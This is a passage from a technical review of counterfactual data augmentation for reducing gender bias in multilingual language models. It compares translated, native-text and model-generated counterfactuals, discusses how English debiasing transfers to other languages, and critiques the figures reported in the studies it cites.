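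Russian has the opposite problem, because past-tense verbs change with the subject's gender, so the paired sentences differ in more than the intended word. Zhou and Lu suggest this grammar makes Russian models more gender-biased. XLM-R, the model they debiased, does not fit that pattern, since its gender score before debiasing was lower in Russian than in any of the other four languages.

A low score can also mean that a model barely understands the language. Qwen 2.5, a Chinese generative model, scored 26.4 in Chinese and 13.0 in Thai. Zhou and Lu caution against taking this as evidence of less bias in Thai, because they say the model does not properly support the language and its Thai output was unintelligible or generic.

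The stereotypes in the test pairs are American. *A Novel Interpretability Metric for Explaining Bias in Language Models* (2024), which examined models from Southeast Asia, kept only the pairs on gender and sexual orientation because conflicts over race and religion differ too much between the regions. By that standard, three of the four bias types in the Thai and Indonesian averages are doubtful. Gender pairs have problems too, and Gamboa and colleagues cite tests that link men to sport through rugby and star quarterbacks, which may mean little elsewhere.

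*Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) points out that translating a test may lower the measured bias, because the stereotypes in it come from English-speaking regions. Translation could also raise estimates of transfer, because a translated test contains few of the stereotypes that the model learned from Thai text, and those are the ones an English correction is most likely to miss. The estimate of 30% to 50% carried over from English may therefore be too high for local stereotypes.

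Native speakers have produced better material for some languages, including the adapted pairs of Fort and colleagues and the Russian gender pairs that Kaneko and colleagues used. Running the English-only XLM-R model on those Russian pairs would give a result for gender alone. Tests built from local text avoid translation, but their results are harder to compare across languages. *From Language to Country to Valence* uses such tests and acknowledges that differences between its languages may come from the texts rather than the languages.

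## Translation, native text and direct generation as sources of counterfactuals

English counterfactuals seem to correct only part of a multilingual model's bias in other languages, so developers may want counterfactuals in the target language. They can swap gendered words in English and translate the result, swap them in text that native speakers wrote, or have a large language model write the altered sentence in the target language.

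| | Translated | Native-text | Directly generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Translation program and English word list | Local text and a checked word list | Model calls for every sentence, plus review |
| Grammar | Mostly sound, but may read like a translation | Agreement errors unless a program repairs them | Good in major languages, weaker in others |
| Cultural content | Comes from the English text | Comes from local writers | Depends on the text or prompt the model starts from |
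| Gender contrast | May vanish or revert | Survives in the swapped word | Fails if the model returns the sentence unchanged |

### Swaps that vanish in translation

Vashishtha and colleagues illustrate CDA with the sentence "The doctor went to his home", in which "his" is swapped for "her". In Bengali, one of the languages they translated into, the two versions are identical because Bengali pronouns don't mark gender.

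1. The original is "The doctor went to his home".
2. The swap produces "The doctor went to her home".
3. A program translates both. Bengali *tār* means "his" or "her", and the verb *gelo* ("went") has one form for both genders, so both sentences become *Ḍāktār tār bāṛi gelo*.
4. The model trains on the same sentence twice and learns nothing about gender.

Sentence pairs with swapped names, such as "Anil went to his home" and "Anita went to her home", remain different when translated into Bengali, as do pairs with swapped nouns, such as "mother" and "father". The Bengali counterfactuals therefore probably corrected associations with names much more than associations with unnamed doctors or engineers. The Bengali DisCo test would not detect this difference, because it uses only names.

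The same thing can happen in other languages without gendered pronouns, among which *Translate With Care* (2025) lists Finnish, Turkish, Persian and Indonesian.

Some gender contrasts also disappear in translation into languages with gender agreement. For *MT-GenEval* (Currey, Nădejde and colleagues, 2022), a test of gender in translation, professional translators translated pairs of English sentences that differed only in gender. "Many of her short stories" and "many of his short stories" both became *muchos de sus relatos cortos* in Spanish, because *sus* agrees with the stories, not their author.

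The translators were told not to add gender where it would sound unnatural. In the development set of 2,400 sentences, 84.7% of the Hindi translations showed the person's gender, compared with 89.0% in Italian, 89.2% in Spanish and 100% in the other five languages. Even a perfect translator would therefore lose about 15% of the gender contrasts in Hindi on text like this.

Speakers may also avoid a gendered form that the grammar allows. *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025) notes that some feminine job titles in Russian may sound derogatory. A good translator might therefore use the masculine title for a woman as well as for a man.

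### Swaps that the translator reverses

Hindi marks the difference between the two sentences about the doctor in the verb instead of the pronoun. "His home" and "her home" are both *apne ghar*, while "went" is *gayā* for a man and *gaī* for a woman. The translation program has to use "her" in the English to choose the Hindi verb form. If it relies on the stereotype instead, it writes *gayā* both times.

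In the earlier example, two-sided CDA turns an English corpus with 80 male doctors and 20 female ones into one with 100 of each. If the translation program then turns 40% of the women into men and makes no errors in the other direction, the translated corpus has 140 male doctors and 60 female ones, so 70% are men instead of the intended 50%. Translating the original text without swaps would give 88% men, so CDA still helps, but the correction is much weaker than the English data suggests.

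In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) measured how often machine translation from English to Italian preserves the gender difference in such pairs. In one pair, the first sentence says that an analyst consulted a librarian "because she knows a lot about books", and the second has "he". The librarian should be *la bibliotecaria* in the first and *il bibliotecario* in the second. A system gets credit only if it translates both correctly, which a counterfactual pair also requires.

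The six systems in the comparison succeeded with between 6.1% and 38.5% of pairs. TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for translation, managed 36.7%. In five of the six systems, most of the successful pairs involved jobs associated with women. Two systems never produced the feminine form of "mechanic". Translation is therefore most likely to lose the sentences that CDA most needs, those about women in jobs associated with men.

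These sentences are unusually hard because each mentions two people and the system has to work out which one the pronoun refers to. On pairs of ordinary Wikipedia sentences, the basic translation models that Currey and colleagues trained got both sentences right for 71% of pairs in German, 63% in French and 80% in Russian. That test's scoring was also more lenient, since it counted a translation as wrong only if it contained a word specific to the wrong gender.

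All these systems are small or several years old, and the leading models of late 2026 probably make fewer such errors. But ChatGPT still made them in September 2025, when Manna and colleagues asked it for Italian translations. It translated "housekeeper" as female although the English sentence used "he", and "farmer" as male although the sentence used "she".

Translation errors tend to favour masculine forms. *ConGA* (2026), which sets out guidelines for marking gender in translations, reports that TowerLLM and mBART overuse masculine forms and underuse feminine ones. It also warns that such output can end up in future training data and amplify the imbalance. Training on translated counterfactuals adds this output deliberately. The imbalance is less of a concern in languages without grammatical gender. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) found no consistent difference in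 quality when systems translated masculine and feminine sentences from English into Basque.

Translation can also change words that have nothing to do with gender. One of the models trained by Currey and colleagues translated into German two versions of a sentence about repairing a relationship, one ending "because I wanted my mother back" and the other "because I wanted my father back". The German version about the father means "because I wanted my father", which is close, but the one about the mother means "because I took care of my mother". Training on this German pair would expose a model to a link between women and caring, although the English sentences differ only in the parent.

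Three commercial systems scored on average 9.6 points higher on the masculine versions of the test sentences than on the feminine ones, on a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation. Wrong gender endings account for some of that gap, but a German speaker checked the sentences with the largest gaps and found that most of the paired translations also differed in quality in parts unrelated to gender.

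### Training on translated counterfactuals

Saunders and Byrne (2020), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem*, tested whether translated counterfactuals work despite these errors. They wanted to correct translation models rather than general language models, but they made their data much as Vashishtha and colleagues did. They swapped gendered words in English sentences, had an untreated translation model translate the results into German, Spanish or Hebrew, and then fine-tuned that model on the new sentence pairs.

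The table gives the percentage of test sentences in which the fine-tuned model chose the right gender for a job title.

| Fine-tuning data | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1 | 49.6 | 51.3 |
| Original sentences, existing translations | 60.7 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| Original sentences, machine-translated | 60.0 | 51.6 | 48.7 |
| Swapped sentences, machine-translated | 63.0 | 53.7 | 48.1 |
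| Originals and swapped sentences together | 64.0 | 52.8 | 48.3 |
| 388 simple sentences, checked by hand | 78.3 | 68.6 | 65.7 |

This design separates the effect of the swap from the effect of machine translation, which the Indian-language experiments could not do. When the text was machine-translated both with and without the swap, swapping raised accuracy by 3.0 points in German and 2.1 in Spanish, and lowered it by 0.6 in Hebrew. Replacing the existing translations of the original sentences with machine translations lowered accuracy by 0.7 points in German, 1.4 in Spanish and 4.9 in Hebrew.

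Saunders and Byrne suspect that the translation model amplified its own bias, because it produced the text meant to correct that bias. In all three languages, the gap between the model's scores for men and for women was also wider after training on machine-translated originals than on the same originals with their existing translations. Hebrew probably suffered most because its translation model had learned from only 185,000 sentence pairs, against 10 million for Spanish and more than 17 million for German. Languages with little digital text are the most likely to need translated counterfactuals, and they also tend to have the weakest translation models.

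The 388 checked sentences did far better than any of the larger sets. They all follow one pattern, "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work", for 194 occupations. A program translated them and a person corrected the result. Accuracy rose by 14 to 19 points, though general translation quality fell somewhat. Like this set, the test consists of sentences with job titles and pronouns, which favours the set. But the checked sentences still did better than the translated counterfactuals after Saunders and Byrne replaced every occupation that appeared in the test.

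Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation*, also tried translating swapped English sentences and judged the results inferior, although they give no figures. They too suggest that the translator shared the bias they were trying to remove. They instead swapped the English sentence and its existing translation separately, using the agreement model that Zmigrod and colleagues built to repair grammar.

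That model rarely changed the articles in French and Italian, so Naik and colleagues added a rule to change them. They also looked up nouns and articles in a dictionary, because the program that produced the new word forms often left the job title unchanged. They kept only short sentences with one gendered pronoun, one occupation and no names, and used at most ten examples for each occupation.

Finally, they discarded every pair whose altered translation was identical to the original. This left between 413 and about 1,040 sentence pairs per language. Fine-tuning on them raised accuracy from 55.8% to 77.2% in Spanish, from 53.5% to 70.6% in French and from 41.2% to 57.3% in Italian, with little loss of translation quality. Fine-tuning on the hand-checked sentences worked about as well as this in Spanish and Italian and better in French, but lowered translation quality more.

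Discarding identical pairs would be just as easy with translated counterfactuals. This filter would remove the two Bengali sentences about the doctor and the Hindi pair in which both verbs are masculine. It would miss the German pair about the mother and father, because those sentences differ in other ways. It could also introduce an imbalance. If a translator fails mostly on women in male-typed jobs, the filter would remove mostly those pairs, leaving few female mechanics, for example, in the data. Developers could count the remaining pairs for each occupation and write extra sentences where there are too few.

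### Translationese and local stereotypes

Even an accurate translation differs from text originally written in the language. It tends to follow the word order and phrasing of the source, keep pronouns that a native writer would leave out, and use standard dictionary words rather than everyday ones. Linguists call this translationese. Vashishtha and colleagues mention it as a weakness of their data and suggest generating counterfactuals directly in each language instead.

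*Cross-Lingual Probing and Community-Grounded Analysis of Gender Bias in Low-Resource Bengali* (Reaj, Das Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the vocabulary problem. A translator may write *shikkhok* for "teacher" and *grihini* for "housewife", where many Bengali speakers would say *teacher*, borrowed from English, and *bou*. Balancing the genders around *shikkhok* may do little to change the gender association that the model has learned for *teacher*. None of the studies of translated counterfactuals checked this, though it would be easy to run the same bias test with formal and colloquial words.

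Translated sentences may also express stereotypes that don't apply in the target culture. Reaj and colleagues took 100 gender-biased sentences from an English collection and 100 from a Chinese one, translated them with Microsoft's Azure service, and had one person judge whether each was still biased and made sense in Bangladesh. This was true of 24% of the English sentences and 33% of the Chinese ones, although a table in the same paper gives 27% and 31%, with slightly different sample sizes. With only one judge, the figures are rough, but most of the stereotypes evidently did not carry over.

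CDA also works by balancing ordinary mentions of men and women, so not every sentence has to express a stereotype. But it can only weaken associations that occur in the text it is applied to. If three-quarters of the stereotypes in an English corpus disappear or make no sense in Bengali, swapping the genders in the translations will mostly miss the stereotypes that Bengali readers recognise.

### Swapping words in native text

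Liang and colleagues used native text for this reason. They took Wikipedia articles in English, German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese, about 27 million word pieces per language, and swapped listed words related to gender, race and religion. They made the word lists by translating an English list with DeepL, a translation program, and checked only the Chinese and German versions by hand.

Chinese suits this method well. The written pronouns 他 ("he") and 她 ("she") differ by one character, and no other word has to agree with them. German and Spanish are harder because other words may also have to change. Liang and colleagues describe no step for repairing agreement. In experiments by Zmigrod and colleagues, plain swapping of this kind damaged a model's Spanish grammar.

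The researchers trained mBERT and XLM-R on the swapped text in all five languages together, which they call multilingual CDA, and compared this approach with ordinary CDA in one language. The table shows the distance from the neutral score of 50 (lower is better) on the gender pairs of CrowS-Pairs, which the researchers had also translated with DeepL.

| Model and training | German | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Average |
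|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, untreated | 8.48 | 2.50 | 4.26 | 3.58 | 4.71 |
| mBERT, ordinary CDA | 12.73 | 0.83 | 22.81 | 3.49 | 9.97 |
| mBERT, multilingual CDA | 10.61 | 2.71 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 4.85 |
| XLM-R, untreated | 7.35 | 8.33 | 8.60 | 3.56 | 6.96 |
| XLM-R, ordinary CDA | 1.37 | 4.17 | 0.26 | 6.98 | 3.20 |
| XLM-R, multilingual CDA | 6.31 | 3.96 | 3.34 | 5.33 | 4.73 |

Multilingual CDA gave better results than ordinary CDA in mBERT but worse results in XLM-R. It brought XLM-R closer to neutral, but on average it left mBERT slightly further from neutral than it was without treatment. The large difference between the two methods in mBERT depends on a single result, the 22.81 for ordinary CDA in Spanish. Without Spanish, mBERT's average distance from neutral is 4.9 untreated, 5.7 with ordinary CDA and 5.2 with multilingual CDA.

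Liang and colleagues do not say which language they used for ordinary CDA. If it was English, their results compare English-only augmentation with pooled augmentation. If it was the language of each test, they compare data in that language alone with data in that language plus four others.

The differences may also be too small to interpret. Most of the Chinese scores differ by multiples of 0.83 points, as they would on a test with 120 pairs. A model choosing at random on 120 pairs would score 3.6 points from neutral on average, so mBERT had little measurable bias before debiasing. Liang and colleagues used a single random seed, so another run could have given different figures. The Chinese scores for multilingual CDA differ by steps a quarter as large, which suggests that they are averages over four ways of fine-tuning the model. If so, they vary less by chance than the scores for ordinary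 CDA, and the comparison is uneven.

On the other bias score, MBE, multilingual CDA consistently reduced mBERT's gender bias, but its results for XLM-R were unstable in Chinese and German and poor in Spanish and Japanese. This is nearly the reverse of the CrowS-Pairs results, where only XLM-R improved.

The paper's main claims rest on a combination of methods. Liang and colleagues added self-debiasing, with the warning sentence translated into each language, and tried techniques that train only a small number of extra parameters. The best combination reduced the average distance to 2.24 in mBERT and 2.02 in XLM-R. In mBERT, however, self-debiasing alone reached 2.64 when done in each language, so adding counterfactuals gained at most 0.4 points. Combining methods helped more in XLM-R, where self-debiasing alone reached only 4.59.

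None of these results shows whether native text corrects local stereotypes better than translated text. The test pairs are again translated from American ones and contain few local stereotypes. The swapped words also come from an English list, so the method does not swap local gendered words that have no counterpart on it. A fair comparison would train the same model on equal amounts of translated and native-text counterfactuals, then test it on stereotypes supplied by speakers of the language.

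Native text also contains relatively few sentences that express a stereotype openly, and searching for them with English examples works poorly. Reaj and colleagues searched 10 million Bengali sentences for those closest in meaning to 100 strongly biased English ones. Of the matches they checked by hand, only 10% to 20% were biased. Liang and colleagues avoided the search by swapping every listed word in a large corpus, but most of the sentences used for training then have little to do with stereotypes.

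### Generating counterfactuals directly

A large language model can rewrite a sentence in its original language and adjust the grammar as it goes. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed comparison of this approach with translation. In it, models made small edits intended to change a sentence's task label rather than gender, for example by turning a sentence about sport into one about travel. The results are therefore useful evidence about how well models edit sentences in different languages, but not about bias.

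Wang and colleagues used English, Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili, and two tasks. One was to identify the topic of a sentence, and the other, called inference, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Three open models with 7, 27 and 70 billion parameters wrote the counterfactuals in three steps:

1. Find the words that determine the current answer.
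2. Choose replacements that should lead to the new answer.
3. Put the replacements into the sentence.

For the translated version, the same model carried out these steps in English and then translated the result.

The researchers measured validity as the share of edits that changed the answer of an mBERT-based classifier. They measured the size of the edits by how similar the original and edited sentences were in meaning, with a score of 1 for no change. The table shows the published scores averaged over the three models and the five languages other than English.

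| | Inference, direct | Inference, translated | Topic, direct | Topic, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity (%) | 40.3 | 44.3 | 83.8 | 87.8 |
| Similarity to the original | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Translation gave slightly more valid counterfactuals in both tasks, mainly because the models were better at editing English. But the translated sentences differed much more from the originals. Some of that difference comes from the scoring. Translated Swahili sentences had similarity scores of only 0.25 to 0.36, yet Swahili speakers rated the two larger models' translations between 80 and 90 out of 100 for preserving the meaning.

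Large edits would be a serious fault in gender CDA. The problem is smaller if a program translates both halves of a pair, as in the Indian-language data, because most of the wording will then match. If developers instead pair a translated counterfactual with a sentence that a native speaker wrote, the problem is larger because the model could learn to associate one gender with translationese.

Wang and colleagues found four common errors in the directly generated sentences.

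- **Copying.** The model returned the sentence unchanged, in 6.7% of cases for topics and 2.1% for inference.
- **Negation.** The model added "not" and left the rest alone, which often failed to change the answer.
- **Inconsistency.** The edited sentence contradicted itself, for example by stating that something happened and that it was forbidden.
- **Wrong language.** The model answered in English when the sentence should have been in Arabic or Swahili.

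Copying and answering in the wrong language could happen just as easily with gender swaps, and a program can detect both. In a small experiment, removing such sentences from the training data improved the model's accuracy in all six languages. The gains were 0.2 to 1.2 points in English, Arabic, German and Spanish. The paper reports larger gains for Hindi and Swahili, but their starting scores match those for the topic task rather than the inference task the experiment was supposed to use.

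### Training on one language or six

Wang and colleagues also trained mBERT on the two tasks, using data in English alone or in all six languages, with and without directly generated counterfactuals. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the three languages that benefited most from the larger set. The figures with counterfactuals are averages over the three models that generated the counterfactuals.

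| Task and test language | English only | English with counterfactuals | Six languages | Six languages with counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Arabic | 60.1 | 56.4 | 63.2 | 64.9 |
| Inference, Hindi | 56.1 | 53.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Inference, Swahili | 48.7 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 56.2 |
| Topic, Arabic | 25.3 | 24.9 | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| Topic, Hindi | 74.7 | 74.4 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Topic, Swahili | 64.6 | 62.6 | 78.8 | 73.7 |

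When the data included counterfactuals, training in six languages beat training in English alone by 5 to 28 points. Most of this gain was there without counterfactuals, although Wang and colleagues present it as an advantage of multilingual augmentation. In Arabic topic classification, for example, models trained on ordinary sentences in six languages scored 29 points higher than models trained on ordinary English sentences. Adding counterfactuals to the six-language data raised accuracy in English and Spanish by 1 to 3 points on both tasks. Among the three languages in the table, it clearly helped only in Arabic inference, and it lowered accuracy in Swahili on both tasks.

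One reason is that many of the edits changed the classifier's answer without changing the true answer, so the training data contained wrong labels. Gender CDA avoids this problem because its labels do not change. But an effect of the extra languages can look like an effect of the counterfactuals in any experiment that, like the one on Indian languages, has no run on unswapped text.

In the appendix's results for six languages on the inference task, training on directly generated counterfactuals gave higher accuracy than training on translated ones in every language except Swahili. The gains ranged from 0.6 points in Hindi to 3.5 in English. In Swahili, the language the models wrote least well, the translated counterfactuals gave 2 points higher accuracy. On the topic task, the two kinds gave about the same results. Although the translated counterfactuals were more often valid, they were usually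 no more useful as training data.

Wang and colleagues report that generating the counterfactuals took 1 to 17 hours of computing per language, depending on the model and task. This takes more computing than swapping words from a list, but it needs no treebank, and the larger burden is likely to be human review. When GPT-4o-mini swapped genders in Ukrainian sentences, native speakers had to correct or discard about four in ten. Newer models should need fewer corrections, at least in languages with plenty of text.

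Having a model invent sentences is riskier than having it edit them. Reaj and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5, a much older OpenAI model, to write gender-biased sentences for their Bengali study. About 90% of the sentences were biased as intended, a far higher rate than searching or translating achieved, but the sentences were repetitive and culturally shallow. If the model instead edited sentences written by Bengali speakers, it would only have to change the names and gendered nouns, and the local content would be kept.

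## Generative models: English-only fine-tuning tested in other languages

Most experiments on transferring CDA from one language to another used small masked models. Today's chatbots are much larger and trained to follow instructions, so the results may not apply to them.

As of 2026, there is very little research on CDA in generative models in more than one language. Liang et al. and Wang et al. made counterfactuals in several languages but trained only masked models on them. Zhou and Lu scored newer generative models but debiased XLM-R, a masked model, and Parihar et al. fine-tuned GPT-2 only in English. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes multilingual debiasing experiments as scarce, citing the survey by Gamboa et al.

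The closest test is *Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs*, in which Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández fine-tuned generative models on English counterfactuals and measured the models' bias in other languages.

### English counterfactuals written by people

The researchers began with seven open models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and dropped three that often continued a text in the wrong language. One of these, Llama 3, kept to the language of the prompt only 15% of the time. They fine-tuned the other four: Aya 23, Aya Expanse, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Both Aya models were built for 23 languages, while Gemma's training text was mostly English.

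The English data came from Panda, a set of about 98,000 sentence pairs in which annotators changed the gender, race or age of the people mentioned. For instance, "women like shopping" becomes "men like shopping". Some rewrites replace "him" with "them", which swapping words from a list of male and female terms would not do. The training set had about 95,000 sentences, or roughly one per pair, so the models were probably trained only on the rewritten versions, which would make this one-sided CDA.

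For comparison, Neplenbroek and colleagues used BiasDPO, a set of 1,100 English prompts, each with a biased and an unbiased answer. They trained on it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer (here, the unbiased one) more probable and the rejected one less probable. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning on the unbiased answers alone.

### Bias by language

The researchers used three tests, all translated from English. CrowS-Pairs covered eight other languages, and StereoSet, scored here in the same way, covered five. MBBQ consists of multiple-choice questions in Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. Some of these questions don't give enough information to answer them, and for those the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype, with 0 as the ideal.

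The table gives the scores before fine-tuning. They cover several kinds of bias, not just gender.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, English | CrowS-Pairs, others | StereoSet, English | StereoSet, others | MBBQ, English | MBBQ, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 67.3 | 57.9 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 0.105 | 0.133 |
| Aya Expanse | 67.8 | 59.5 | 61.9 | 53.2 | 0.034 | 0.059 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8 | 62.2 | 57.7 | 53.2 | −0.001 | 0.018 |
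| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1 | 59.3 | 66.1 | 57.4 | 0.038 | 0.085 |

Every model looks more biased in English on the sentence pairs, but more biased in the other languages on the questions. This makes it hard to tell in which languages the models most need correcting.

Translated tests may also miss local stereotypes. *SESGO* (2025), a Spanish test of generative models, compared translated prompts with a fuller set that included culturally specific expressions. At least five of the six models had higher bias scores on the fuller set.

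Fine-tuning on Panda lowered bias outside English in nearly every case on all three tests. For Llama 3.1, the researchers separated the StereoSet scores by type of bias. Gender bias fell in all six languages: English, French, German, Spanish, Korean and Turkish. Race bias did not fall in French or German, although Panda covers race too. The reduction in gender bias may have transferred more reliably because gender is the largest part of Panda.

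The languages that benefited most differed from test to test. On CrowS-Pairs, the correction transferred well to French and German but poorly to Spanish, Catalan and Maltese. On StereoSet, it transferred best to Korean and French. On MBBQ, bias fell more in Dutch and Turkish than in English. Korean and Turkish are unrelated to English, so relatedness to English explains this pattern no better than it explained the results for mBERT.

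These results do not show how much of the improvement came from changing the people in the sentences. Ordinary fine-tuning on BiasDPO's preferred answers did little to reduce bias, so English fine-tuning is not enough by itself, though that dataset is only about a hundredth the size of Panda. A better comparison would be to train the same models on Panda's original sentences, before the annotators changed them.

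DPO reduced bias on all three tests only in the two Aya models, and it worked better in English than in other languages. The researchers suspect that it would have reduced bias more with a larger dataset.

### Does a language's share of the training data predict transfer?

Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the correction transfers better to languages with more training data. They did not know exactly what text most of the models were trained on, so they estimated each language's share of the training data from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

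The evidence for this comes mainly from a separate experiment on toxicity (insults, threats and other abusive language). In the Gemma and Llama models, toxicity fell more in languages with more data, with absolute correlations of 0.30 to 0.60. The Aya models showed no such relationship.

For bias, the correlation was statistically significant in only one of six models (the four above, plus the versions of Gemma and Llama without instruction training). In both Gemma models, languages with more data tended to benefit less. CrowS-Pairs covers only eight languages besides English, too few to settle the question. The evidence that data share predicts transfer is therefore much weaker for gender bias than the paper's abstract suggests.

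Bias and toxicity also responded to different methods. Fine-tuning on non-toxic English comments made the models more toxic, while DPO made them less toxic in every language group tested. Reducing toxicity across languages is therefore poor evidence that CDA will work.

### Damage to other languages

To check for side effects, the researchers had each model continue up to 1,000 everyday sentences per language, such as "The door was already open". A program checked whether each continuation was entirely in the language of the prompt. After fine-tuning on Panda, this was true much less often. The models also answered general-knowledge questions less accurately, and their continuations contained fewer new words.

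In English, the models did not switch to another language, but their question answering got worse and their wording became less varied. Fluency, measured narrowly as how predictable the text is to another model, was mainly a problem with DPO. It fell in the Aya models, although their wording became more varied.

The wrong-language output may come from training on English alone rather than from the counterfactuals, since fine-tuning on ordinary English comments in the toxicity experiment had a similar effect. If so, counterfactuals in the target language might avoid the problem. Neplenbroek and colleagues recommend debiasing in the language in which people will use the model, but they did not test this.

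Stopping early would probably not help much, because in Llama 3.1 most of the drop in bias and much of the damage came in the first 20% to 30% of training on Panda.

The damage also makes the lower CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet scores harder to trust, since random choices score about 50. This is less of a problem with MBBQ, because the researchers counted only the questions that a model could answer when ordinary first names replaced the groups in the stereotype. Bias still fell on that test, so lost language ability is unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

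### Unlearning stereotypes in English

In *Multilingual Amnesia*, Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) also corrected Aya Expanse in English and tested it in other languages, but they worked on stereotypes about nationality and did not use CDA. One question was "I know a person who is 'wealthy.' The person is:", and the possible answers were South Korean, three other nationalities and "Unknown". Their training made the stereotyped answer less probable and "Unknown" more probable.

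After training in English, the model gave far fewer stereotyped answers in all ten languages tested, including Hindi, Korean and Indonesian. But it may have only learned to choose "Unknown" in questions of this form, and may still associate South Koreans with wealth. The researchers had to add a penalty for diverging from the original model, because without one the trained model also gave neutral answers to unrelated questions.

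A second experiment supports this doubt. When Farashah and colleagues made the model unlearn facts about fictional authors in one language, its answers in the other languages still mostly contained them. Answering "Unknown" may therefore transfer across languages more easily than a change in what the model has learned. CDA aims to make that kind of change, so good transfer of "Unknown" answers is little evidence of whether CDA's effects would transfer.

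### Anti-bias instructions in English and Dutch

Developers can also add instructions to the prompt without changing the model. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested this in English and Dutch on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two older OpenAI models. They took 70 requests, such as a loan application or a job offer, varied the person's gender, age and background, and compared the probability that the model would answer "Yes".

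When the request stated the person's gender, both models favoured women in both languages. The largest gap was in GPT-3.5's Dutch answers, where a woman's chance of a "Yes" was 10.6 percentage points higher than a man's among requests without a near-certain answer. When only a name indicated gender, the difference was significant just for GPT-3.5 in Dutch.

The researchers also had the models summarise the requests, removed the words that revealed who the person was, and repeated the yes-or-no test on the summaries. Gender made no significant difference in either language.

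The best instruction told the model to ignore demographics, act as an unbiased expert and follow the steps provided. It reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27%, averaged over both models and languages. That figure combines gender with age and background, so the reduction for gender alone could be larger or smaller.

These models already favoured women, so swapping only male words for female ones, as Görge and colleagues did, could widen the gap. The effect of two-sided CDA on decisions like these is unknown.

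### Gender differences compared with human self-reports

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (May 2026), Choi, Ahn and colleagues measured how much gender bias remained in six more recent models, testing each in English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese. They told each model that it had decided to hire "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and asked it to rate the candidate on 100 statements from a standard personality questionnaire. They repeated this 400 times for each combination of model, language and sex.

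The largest differences were in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The researchers measured them with Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average ratings ($M$) divided by the average spread ($SD$, the standard deviation):

$$d=\frac{M_{\text{women}}-M_{\text{men}}}{(SD_{\text{women}}+SD_{\text{men}})/2}$$

A positive value means the model rated women as more emotional. The first row of the table comes from an earlier survey in which people described themselves, with Hong Kong standing in for mainland China.

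| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human self-reports | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In Korean, Claude gave women an average rating of 3.22 and men 2.81 on a scale from 1 to 5, a gap of 0.41. The effect size of 2.04 is five times the figure for Koreans' descriptions of themselves, but that doesn't mean the gap in ratings was five times as wide. The effect size is large because the spread was only 0.20. In people, the spread reflects differences between individuals, but here it reflects how much Claude's ratings of the same imaginary candidate varied between runs. A model that gave almost the same answer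 every time could therefore have a huge effect size even with a tiny gap.

The same problem affects the comparison between languages. Multiplying Claude's English effect size by its spread of 0.28 gives a gap of about 0.41, the same as in Korean. Claude's answers varied less in Korean, but the gap between women and men was no larger. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had smaller effect sizes in Korean than in English, so the audit does not show that bias is generally worse outside English.

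The content of a stereotype can change with the language. For each model, Choi and colleagues ranked the 16 emotionality statements by the size of the gender gap in each language. Claude's English and Japanese rankings were similar, with a correlation of 0.83, but the correlation between English and Korean was only 0.26. If this is typical, a correction based on the strongest English associations could miss some of the strongest Korean ones.

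CDA is also meant to stop a candidate's sex alone from affecting how anxious the model assumes the person to be, not to match the human figures. DeepSeek's 0.11 in Chinese is far below the human figure. The researchers call this "suppression", but it would be close to ideal for CDA.

The audit measures the bias left in finished models and does not test augmentation or any other correction. Choi and colleagues suggest that safety training done mostly in English may not carry over to other languages, but they could not separate this from the effects of the original training text.

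Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found a clearer sign of a safeguard that works only in English. They gave GPT-5.2 4,900 prompts covering nine kinds of bias, each in English and Swahili. The model refused 169 of the English prompts and none of the Swahili ones.

### What masked models cannot tell us

In experiments on generative models, as in those on masked models, correcting bias in English can reduce it in other languages, but unevenly. The size of the effect can't be compared between the two kinds of model, because CrowS-Pairs scores are usually calculated differently for generative models.

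Researchers also cannot use results from mBERT to predict side effects in generative models. They normally use mBERT to fill in blanks or classify text, so they would not see a tendency to switch into English halfway through an answer. mBERT's starting bias may differ from a chatbot's, because mBERT has not been trained on instructions or human preferences, and that training can change how a model treats men and women. A correction that brings mBERT close to neutral could therefore bias a chatbot in the opposite direction.

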